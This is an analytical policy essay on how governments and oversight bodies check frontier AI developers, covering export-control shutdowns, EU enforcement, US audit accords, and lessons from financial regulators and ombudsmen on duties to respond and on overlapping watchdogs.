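On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department showed that a government could take a frontier model off the market without an AI regulator. It sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before the company gave any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it had to shut both models down worldwide. Small Wars Journal's *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's complaint that no coherent legal framework governs when officials may do this.

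In effect, the letter gave the department consent power over models that were already on sale, without requiring approval from a court or agreement among oversight bodies. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the trigger was apparently a report from Amazon about a way around the models' safeguards. It criticises the decision as arbitrary because there were no formal tests or agreed thresholds behind it. Customers everywhere lost a product they were using. Because the government was already in conflict with Anthropic, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was worried about safety or punishing the company.

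The legal basis was doubtful too. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. Export rules restrict the release of technology to foreigners, but a chatbot user receives only the model's answers. A Harvard Law Review blog essay points out that the letter targeted the models and named no controlled item that their answers would disclose. The department's own export bureau had previously held that simply being able to obtain something does not count as a release.

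The government still had a case for the restriction. If officials believed that anyone could turn the models to dangerous uses, waiting months for a statute or an evaluation would have been irresponsible, and they may have had intelligence they couldn't publish. They also lifted the restriction fairly quickly. Reddie (2026) describes a second letter, two weeks after the first, in which the commerce secretary found the safeguards good enough for a list of trusted partners to use Mythos 5. The department let Anthropic restore both models on 1 July.

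The order also affected OpenAI. On 26 June the company confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to trusted organisations that the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). Stratfor warned that such limits could slow American companies and help their Chinese rivals.

Officially, the United States has no licensing system for AI. As NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes, an executive order that June disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The order also set up a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities. An article in Just Security argues that Congress would have to authorize a compulsory system. The order did provide for a voluntary framework for reviewing models, which the administration reportedly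 finished in August but declined to publish. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls this framework "voluntary" in name only, and a Lawfare analysis in October also called the result a licensing system in practice.

Developers that have seen Anthropic lose two products will probably treat a government request as an order, which makes CAISI's requests harder to refuse even though its formal powers haven't changed. The episode may also damage the trust that made voluntary testing useful, because CAISI belongs to the department that sent the letter.

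### The AI Office and the state transparency laws

The EU gives its regulator clearer powers. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce them a year later. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, the office can demand documents and test the model, then order a correction, impose a fine or have the model withdrawn. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

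The AI Office has binding power, but it lacks consent power because developers don't need its approval to release a model. It can evaluate a model if the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a large-scale risk. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Office to such risks, and the Office can appoint outside experts to run the evaluations.

The EU AI Office will probably need outside evaluators. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the staff of its evaluation unit at 36. The UK AI Security Institute, which has no power to issue orders, had more than 100 technical staff in 2025.

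The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that the EU's technology commissioner did not name the recipients. The requests are a more cautious step than the Commerce Department's letter, but they follow published rules, and a company can challenge the Office's decisions in court.

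The Office also relies less on developers to volunteer information. Members of the public can complain to it, companies that build on a model can report its developer, and insiders can use a confidential whistleblowing channel. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, wanted the Office to be more active. He objected that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

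American states mainly require disclosure. California's law, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a plan for catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must disclose their risk assessments and how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours.

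Neither law requires a model to pass a test, but large developers must now publish a plan, which turns some of the graders' complaints into legal questions. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards its own plan required. OpenAI denied it. The group could not sue, since only the attorney general can enforce the law.

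This kind of law can also make plans worse. A company risks a penalty if it publishes a precise promise and breaks it, but risks very little by promising to "consider appropriate measures". Graders can help by giving the vague plan a low mark even when it is legal.

### The auditors that six companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

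- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure the company deals with any problems

The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. His AI task force has taken a firmer tone, warning in October that it would not tolerate a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

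On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that each company will form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and will have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee review compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. But Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

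The companies choose the auditors, and the accord doesn't define who qualifies or what independence requires. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with very different audits. One might hire a firm that helped design the controls, or agree to a scope so narrow that the main risks fall outside it. The point is sound, though Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

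A company that chooses its own auditor can be much more likely to pass. Suppose a company's controls are too weak, and any competent auditor has a 70% chance of concluding this. If someone else assigns the auditor, the company passes 30% of the time. If the company can ask three auditors what they expect to conclude and hire the most favourable, it fails only when all three would have failed it. If their judgments are independent, the chance of that is 0.7³, or about 34%, so the company passes about 66% of the time. In practice an auditor can't know its conclusion before starting work, but it can hint at the likely result, and it will want the company's business next year.

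The auditors report to the board committee, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results or send them to the government. After a bad report, the committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes the problem, but nothing in the accord stops a release in the meantime. A diligent committee could still insist on a delay, as OpenAI's safety committee has reportedly done twice. Directors may find that harder at a company with a dominant founder, such as Meta or SpaceX.

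The audits could still be useful. An auditor with good access may find faults that the company wants to fix, as the government institutes did in 2025. Directors who have read a written warning can't easily claim later that nobody told them, which could matter in court. And if a company advertises a favourable audit while hiding the serious findings, the FTC or a state attorney general might be able to treat that as deception. Either office would first have to learn what the auditor had found, from a whistleblower or by demanding the report.

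## Duties to respond, and one regulator or several: evidence from other fields

Six AI companies have agreed to hire auditors who will report to the companies' own boards, and the companies will not have to reply to anyone outside. Financial regulators and public auditors have much longer experience of requiring written replies to advice, and some count how often the advice is followed.

### How the EU grades an explanation

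The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) brings together the EU's central banks and financial regulators to look for dangers to the financial system as a whole. It can't give orders, but it can issue a recommendation with a deadline. The recipient must then tell the ESRB, the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission what it has done, or justify doing nothing.

Experts from the ESRB's member institutions grade the reply. According to the ESRB's *Summary Compliance Report* (2026), full compliance earns 1 point, partial compliance 0.5 and non-compliance 0. Doing nothing also earns 1 point if the explanation is good enough. The experts then add up the weighted points for each part of a recommendation, and a total of 0.9 or more usually counts as "fully compliant".

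This can lead to a body being graded "fully compliant" with a recommendation after declining its main request. In 2019 the ESRB asked the European Banking Authority (EBA) to write guidelines on how national authorities should share information about foreign banks' branches, and to monitor the sharing. The EBA wrote no guidelines but explained why, which earned it 1 point on a part worth 70% of the grade. Its monitoring earned 0.75 on the other 30%. The total was 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.925, which counted as "fully compliant".

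The ESRB also asked 31 authorities to share the information. It graded 28 of them "fully compliant" and found that the other three had sufficiently explained their inaction. Yet only two exchanges of the kind it wanted had taken place, involving four authorities.

The authorities had decent reasons. Most already had the information they needed, and guidelines would have been pointless for so few exchanges. An act-or-explain duty is meant to let people decline advice that proves unnecessary. But anyone who saw only the grades would think much more had changed than actually had.

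The graders may also be lenient because, although they don't assess their own country, they assess colleagues who may assess them next time. In this exercise, everyone with a poor provisional grade had a chance to explain further, and all of them received a better final grade. High grades are common elsewhere too. The ESRB found most recipients fully or largely compliant in the three assessments it completed between April 2025 and March 2026. All recipients of its recommendation on banks' capital buffers were also found fully or largely compliant, according to A&O Shearman's *European Systemic Risk Board Assessment of Implementation of its Recommendation* (2024).

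Housing was a harder test, because limits on mortgages stop some people from buying a home. In June 2019 the ESRB made recommendations to six countries where it thought the housing market could endanger the financial system. The ESRB's *Compliance report* (2023) divides these recommendations into 18 parts and finds that the countries had acted on 13 by October 2022. They had not acted on four, and had a sufficient explanation for only two of those. The remaining part depended on a law that the country had not passed.

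Thirteen out of 18 is a respectable result for non-binding advice. However, some governments might have acted without it, and the risks were still elevated in all six countries. Germany received similar advice in 2021. It adopted neither of the recommended limits on mortgages, one relative to the home's value and the other to the borrower's income, but it explained why. The ESRB's *Compliance report of Country-specific Recommendations of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2024) grades Germany "fully compliant".

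### The Bank of England's version

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has a similar arrangement with Britain's two main financial regulators, the FCA and the PRA. When the committee makes a recommendation, the regulator must act on it as soon as reasonably practicable, or explain in writing how far it has not acted and why. The committee can make recommendations about all firms or a type of firm, but not about how a regulator should treat a particular firm.

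The committee's recommendations aren't graded as the ESRB's are, so there is no comparable compliance rate, but regulators acted quickly on its best-known recommendation. In June 2014 the committee recommended that loans of 4.5 times the borrower's income or more make up no more than 15% of a lender's new mortgages. The regulators had put the limit into effect by October.

The committee has advantages that most watchdogs lack. According to the Bank of England's *The contribution of the Financial Policy Committee to UK financial stability*, its members include six of the Bank's executives and the head of the FCA. One of those executives heads the PRA, so the heads of both regulators help to write the recommendations they receive and can object before the committee adopts anything they would refuse. The committee can also give the regulators binding directions on some subjects, including mortgage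 limits, so it might be able to override a refusal.

The duty to comply or explain does not apply to the Treasury. If the FPC had urged the Treasury to designate cloud and AI suppliers sooner, as a parliamentary committee wanted, the Treasury would not have had to act or give the FPC a formal explanation for not acting.

### Why high implementation rates can mislead

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can't compel an agency to follow its recommendations, but the agency must tell Congress what it has done or plans to do in response. The GAO made 1,833 new recommendations in the 2025 financial year (GAO (2026)). By January 2026, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations it had made five years earlier, according to Legis1, a news service that covers Congress.

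Public ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about government, often report even higher rates. The ombudsman for local government in England has reported compliance by councils above 99% in recent years. But councils have usually agreed to the remedy before the ombudsman counts it, so the figure mainly measures whether they do what they agreed to do.

| Recommendations | Headline result | What counts as success |
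|---|---|---|
| ESRB, information on bank branches | All 31 authorities graded positively | Action or a good explanation |
| ESRB, housing in six countries | Action on 13 of 18 parts | Any action, even if incomplete |
| GAO, to federal agencies | 77% after five years | GAO accepts that the agency has done it |
| Local government ombudsman | Above 99% | Council provides an agreed remedy |

The rates also give every recommendation equal weight. Suppose a watchdog makes 90 recommendations that are cheap to carry out and 10 that are expensive, and a ministry accepts only the cheap ones. The implementation rate is 90%, even though the ministry has refused every expensive change. If the watchdog stops recommending expensive changes the next year and the ministry accepts all the cheap ones again, the rate rises to 100%.

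The GAO's recommendations to Congress vary widely in how much money is at stake and how much opposition they are likely to face. FEDmanager's *GAO* reports that nearly a quarter of more than 1,150 recommendations since 2000 remained unresolved in April 2026. One of the largest potential savings, which the GAO thinks could reach $157 billion over ten years, would come from making Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, pay the same price for certain services wherever patients receive them. Those who now receive that money have a strong reason to oppose the change, but it counts as one recommendation, just as advice to update a form would.

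Britain had a similar case in 2024. The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman recommended compensating women because officials had been slow to write to them about a rise in their pension age. This could have cost up to £10.5 billion. The government apologised for the delay in writing but refused to pay. Despite such a refusal, an ombudsman could report a nearly perfect acceptance rate if the government accepted hundreds of its smaller recommendations that year.

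It is also hard to check whether recommendations have been carried out. Much of the evidence comes from the organisation that received the recommendation, which may report that it has trained its staff when it has only sent them slides. Even when an organisation has carried out a recommendation, that doesn't show the watchdog influenced it, because some organisations would have made the change anyway. The most useful figure would be the share of recommendations that the recipient first resisted and later carried out, but few watchdogs publish it.

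On that measure the GAO might do better than the ombudsman, because a body whose recommendations are always accepted may be asking for too little. But it might also be asking for exactly the right things, so a low acceptance rate doesn't prove that a body is courageous.

### The FCA and its complaints commissioner

The Treasury appoints the Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner, who reviews complaints about the FCA and the other financial regulators. The commissioner can recommend an apology, a change of practice or compensation. The regulator must reply and say what it will do, but it need not accept the recommendation.

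The Financial Regulators Complaints Commissioner's *Annual Report 2025/26* (2026) counts 34 recommendations, of which the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) declined three, which gives an acceptance rate of 91%. *The Financial Conduct Authority's response to the Complaints Commissioner's Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) counts two refusals and an acceptance rate of 94%. Both rates are high, but the refusals concerned some of the most serious criticism.

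Two of the three involved the British Steel Pension Scheme. In 2017 thousands of its members gave up secure pensions after taking advice that was often unsuitable. Complaints from 189 of them reached the commissioner, Rachel Kent, who found in March 2026 that the FCA had been "consistently behind the curve" in preventing and responding to the bad advice. Brown reports in *FCA 'consistently behind the curve' on British Steel* that Kent thought the FCA had known about significant risks in the market well before these workers had to choose.

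The FCA refused Kent's request to reconsider its rejection of the complaint. She also asked it to publish what it had learned, and it pointed to material it had already published. Kent didn't count this as acceptance because the material was older than her report, so the two totals differ.

Kent was disappointed that the FCA had rejected "a consistent body of independent findings". In 2022, the National Audit Office and a Commons committee had also criticised the FCA's handling of the case. The FCA answered that it had already made many of the changes the earlier reviews had asked for, including banning advisers from charging only customers who went ahead with a transfer and collecting much more data on pension transfers. The reviews examined many of the same events, but that was not the FCA's reason for rejecting them.

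These improvements probably matter more to future pensioners than an admission of fault would. Kent wanted advisers to have enough capital to compensate their customers, but the FCA feared that this would drive small firms out of business and make advice harder to get. Someone can accept all of that and still think the FCA acted too late in 2017.

The other refusal was of Kent's recommendation that the FCA contribute to one complainant's losses because it had been slow to act against a firm. The FCA accepted that it had missed opportunities and paid £500 for the distress, but nothing for the losses. Its policy is to consider paying for financial losses only when it has clearly and significantly failed and was the sole or primary cause of the loss. Complainants rarely meet that test because a firm is nearly always involved too.

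The FCA's position is partly reasonable, because Parliament protected it from lawsuits for damages, and a regulator that had to compensate every victim of a bad firm would in effect become the industry's insurer. But the law lets the commissioner recommend compensation wherever it seems appropriate. The regulators added the stricter test themselves, so the organisations under review largely decided when they would have to pay.

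The FCA was more willing to pay complainants for how it had handled their complaints, and accepted all six recommendations to increase such payments. It also accepted a recommendation that will take a lot of work, to investigate complaints about The House Crowd, a failed lending platform. It had refused to consider them because it thought they had arrived too late, but Kent disagreed.

The agreement rate depends heavily on which complaints are counted. The FCA reports that Kent fully agreed with its decisions in 89% of 100 ordinary complaints but only 7% of 262 complaints that people had brought in groups. The combined rate is about 107 of 362, or 30%. The 30% figure is a little unfair because it counts the 189 steelworkers separately although they made much the same complaint, while the 89% figure excludes them.

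The duty to reply forced the FCA to put its reasons before Parliament in July 2026, next to Kent's report, though it didn't change the FCA's mind about British Steel. Anyone could then compare the two and see that the two sides had counted the refusals differently.

### Whether two watchdogs are safer than one

The political scientist Martin Landau argued in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) that government could protect itself against failure by giving several agencies the same job, which administrators usually see as waste. He borrowed the argument from engineering. A car with two separate braking systems can still stop if one fails, even though neither system is any better than before.

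If each agency has a 20% chance of missing a danger, and they fail independently, two agencies both miss it 4% of the time and three all miss it 0.8% of the time. Each extra agency cuts the chance that all of them miss the danger by 80%, while adding only its own cost to the total. The benefit is much smaller if the agencies share a cause of failure, just as two brakes that share a leaking pipe are not much safer than one.

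An agency, unlike a backup brake in a car, may work less hard because another can do the same job. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) models this problem. In the model, agencies choose how hard to work, and each may hope that another will do the job, so several agencies can perform worse than one. Extra agencies help most when none of them cares much about the government's goal, and least when one of them cares a lot, because the others can leave the work to it.

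Suppose, to simplify, that an investigation costs an agency £4 million and has an 80% chance of finding a hidden danger. Finding it is worth £10 million to every agency, whoever does the work. A single agency will investigate, because the expected benefit is £8 million (0.8 × £10 million), twice the cost.

A second agency that knows the first is investigating could raise the chance of finding the danger from 80% to 96% by investigating too. The extra 16 percentage points are worth £1.6 million to it, less than the investigation costs, so it doesn't investigate. The public pays for two agencies but is no better protected than it would be with one.

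If neither agency knows what the other is doing, the public gets even less. If each investigates with probability q, an investigation is worth £8 million × (1 − 0.8q), because it adds something only if the other agency hasn't found the danger. In equilibrium, this equals the £4 million cost, so q is 0.625. Each agency then has a 0.8 × 0.625, or 50%, chance of finding the danger, and the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.5², or 75%. That chance keeps falling as more agencies are added.

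| Agencies | Chance of finding the danger if all investigate | Chance if each may leave it to the others |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 96% | 75% |
| 3 | 99.2% | 65% |
| 5 | 99.97% | 58% |

Sharing files can restore much of Landau's benefit. If the first agency's evidence cut the cost of a second investigation to £1.5 million, the second agency would also investigate, and the chance would return to 96%. In practice, the chance would probably be somewhat lower, because an agency that relies on another's evidence can also repeat its mistakes.

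Agencies care about credit as well as results. When Grok's images were in the news, regulators in many countries opened cases within weeks, perhaps because none wanted to be the one that had done nothing. Agencies are more likely to leave the work to others when a risk is dull or hidden. Britain's slow designation of cloud suppliers fits that description better, because the Treasury and the regulators could each wait for the other to act.

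American banking offers unusually good evidence on what a second regulator adds. Federal and state examiners take turns inspecting many state-chartered banks, on a schedule the banks don't choose. Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014) to compare how the two treated the same banks. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state examiners. More banks failed in states where the state examiners were more lenient.

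The federal examiners were valuable because they disagreed with the state examiners. They gave less weight to the local economy, so they probably noticed problems that a state examiner was inclined to excuse. A third examiner who shared the state's outlook would have added little.

### Coordinating or merging

Governments that find overlap untidy often want to merge the agencies. In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), the law professors Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi argue that coordination is often a better answer, because overlapping powers are common and hard to remove. They describe four kinds of tools:

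- duties to consult another agency before acting
- written agreements about who does what
- joint rules or policies
- coordination by the president's office

A duty to consult can constrain an agency. American agencies must consult wildlife officials before approving a project that could harm an endangered species. The agency can formally disregard the officials' opinion, but it risks losing in court if it does. Joint rules take more effort than consultation, but they can spare companies from contradictory demands. Freeman and Rossi's main example is the 2010 standards for cars, which the environmental and road safety agencies wrote together so that manufacturers could design one fleet to satisfy both.

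Written agreements take less effort to make but are easier to ignore. In the ESRB's exercise on bank branches, 27 of the 31 authorities earned full marks for having such agreements, but the graders found no concrete evidence that anyone had used them for the information in question. Coordination can also remain limited when a law requires it. Legis1 reports that in June 2026 the GAO found several federal agencies had not fully carried out a 2024 act that requires them to track and publish their progress on working together.

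A major advantage of a merged regulator is that everyone knows whom to blame. It can't claim that another agency was handling the matter, and a company can't play it off against another regulator. It can also afford specialists whom five small offices would have to share. Britain's planned single body for police biometrics should have the same advantages.

But with a merged regulator, a company needs to win over only one set of officials, and a government can abolish the whole body with one act, even if its head is protected from dismissal. Britain merged most of its financial supervision into the Financial Services Authority around the turn of the century, then abolished the authority in 2013 and split its work between the FCA and the PRA. Ministers had good grounds, because the authority had supervised banks poorly before the 2008 crisis, but a government with worse motives could have used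 the same procedure.

Several regulators are harder to win over than one. If a company has a 30% chance of winning over each of three regulators, and the chances are independent, it has a 2.7% chance of winning over all of them. However, this protection disappears if the company can choose which of them supervises it. Countrywide, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, moved from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Critics thought the thrift office was more lenient, and Congress abolished it after the financial crisis.

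Having several regulators also leads to more false alarms, which Landau's example of the brakes leaves out. If each of three regulators independently has a 5% chance of opening an unjustified case against a harmless product, the chance that at least one opens such a case is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. That risk may be acceptable when the aim is to catch a model that could help someone make a weapon, but it is too high for a tool that suggests recipes.

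The four Canadian privacy commissioners who examined Clearview combined some advantages of both designs. Their joint investigation saved money and gave the company a single set of questions. Three of them later issued separate orders under their own laws, so a minister or court in one province could not have stopped all three. But because the commissioners relied on the same evidence, they were open to the same mistakes.

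Such cooperation needs legal permission, because confidentiality laws can prevent regulators from sharing what companies tell them. It also needs a rule about which regulator acts first. One agency could lead each case, with the others free to open their own investigations if it does nothing for, say, three months. This would make one agency clearly responsible without letting it block a case by failing to act.

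### The democratic objection

A serious objection to making a government give way when several independent bodies agree that it is wrong is that nobody elected those bodies. Suppose Parliament creates five bodies and lets each of them only advise. If their agreement could bind ministers, the five could give themselves a power that Parliament had withheld from each of them, just by talking to each other.

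The objection holds even if the bodies are right, because a legislature has to weigh their concerns against others. Adding more bodies with narrow jobs doesn't create one that can do this broader weighing. A government that expected to be bound by their agreement would also have a reason to create fewer watchdogs, or to appoint at least one person who would reliably dissent.

This is a good argument against a veto but a poor one against a duty to respond, because an elected government can keep the final decision and still have to make its refusal public, give reasons and defend them. Several countries have laws that work this way.

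In 1967, after a long quarrel between a government and the governor of the Bank of Canada, Canada gave its finance minister the power to order the bank to follow a particular monetary policy. Any such order must be specific, written and public. No minister used the power in the next fifty years. Ministers presumably knew that voters could punish them for a bad order.

An independent body can also have a duty to respond to an elected government. Under the *Financial Services Act 2012*, the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee must answer the Treasury's recommendations and give reasons for any that it doesn't intend to follow. The Treasury must publish the answer and lay it before Parliament. In December 2025 the committee welcomed that year's recommendations, according to A&O Shearman's *BoE response to HMT's remit and recommendations for 2025/26* (2026). If the committee can answer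 publicly and remain independent, a similar duty to answer a watchdog would presumably leave ministers' authority intact.

Britain's Climate Change Act 2008 adds a parliamentary vote to the duty to respond. An independent committee recommends a limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers can choose a different limit if they publish their reasons, but both Houses of Parliament must approve whichever limit they choose. Ministers followed the committee's advice on the first six limits. As with other recommendations, accepting the advice was easier than carrying it out. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful.

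Courts can also test a minister's reasons without taking over the decision. In 2006 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that official leaflets had misled people about how safe their company pensions were. Ministers rejected the finding, and pensioners sued. In *Bradley* (2008) the Court of Appeal held that a minister may reject an ombudsman's finding only for a cogent reason, and that preferring another view is not enough. The ministers had no such reason for rejecting the finding about the leaflets.

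*Bradley* suggests a sensible division between questions of fact and political choices. Whether a leaflet was misleading is largely a question of fact, so a minister who contradicts the investigators about it should have to show where they went wrong. Courts rightly give ministers much more freedom over political choices, such as whether to spend billions on compensation.

A legislature could require a stronger response when oversight bodies agree. One body's recommendation might require a written answer within two months. If three bodies with different jobs made the same recommendation, a minister who rejected it might have to defend the refusal in a debate and put it to a vote. The bodies would need different jobs because otherwise fourteen privacy commissioners who agreed would count as fourteen separate bodies. Agreement would then have a definite legal effect without giving the bodies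 a veto.

This scheme would have weaknesses. Bodies might dilute a recommendation to win the third signature, and a government with a large majority would win the vote. Ministers could also send a late or empty reply, and although a court can order them to send an overdue reply, it can't easily make them send a good one. Some reasons must also stay secret. Kent can see the FCA's confidential files, but confidentiality rules sometimes let her tell a complainant only that the FCA acted reasonably, not why. An AI developer or a security ministry would have many more secrets, so somebody independent would need to read the full reasons on the public's behalf.

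AI companies are not elected, so they can't use the democratic objection for themselves. They can fairly insist that their legal duties come from law rather than from a consensus among regulators. But a law could require a developer to publish its reasons for rejecting an evaluator's warning. The developer would still be free to release the model, and customers, investors and courts could judge its reasons.
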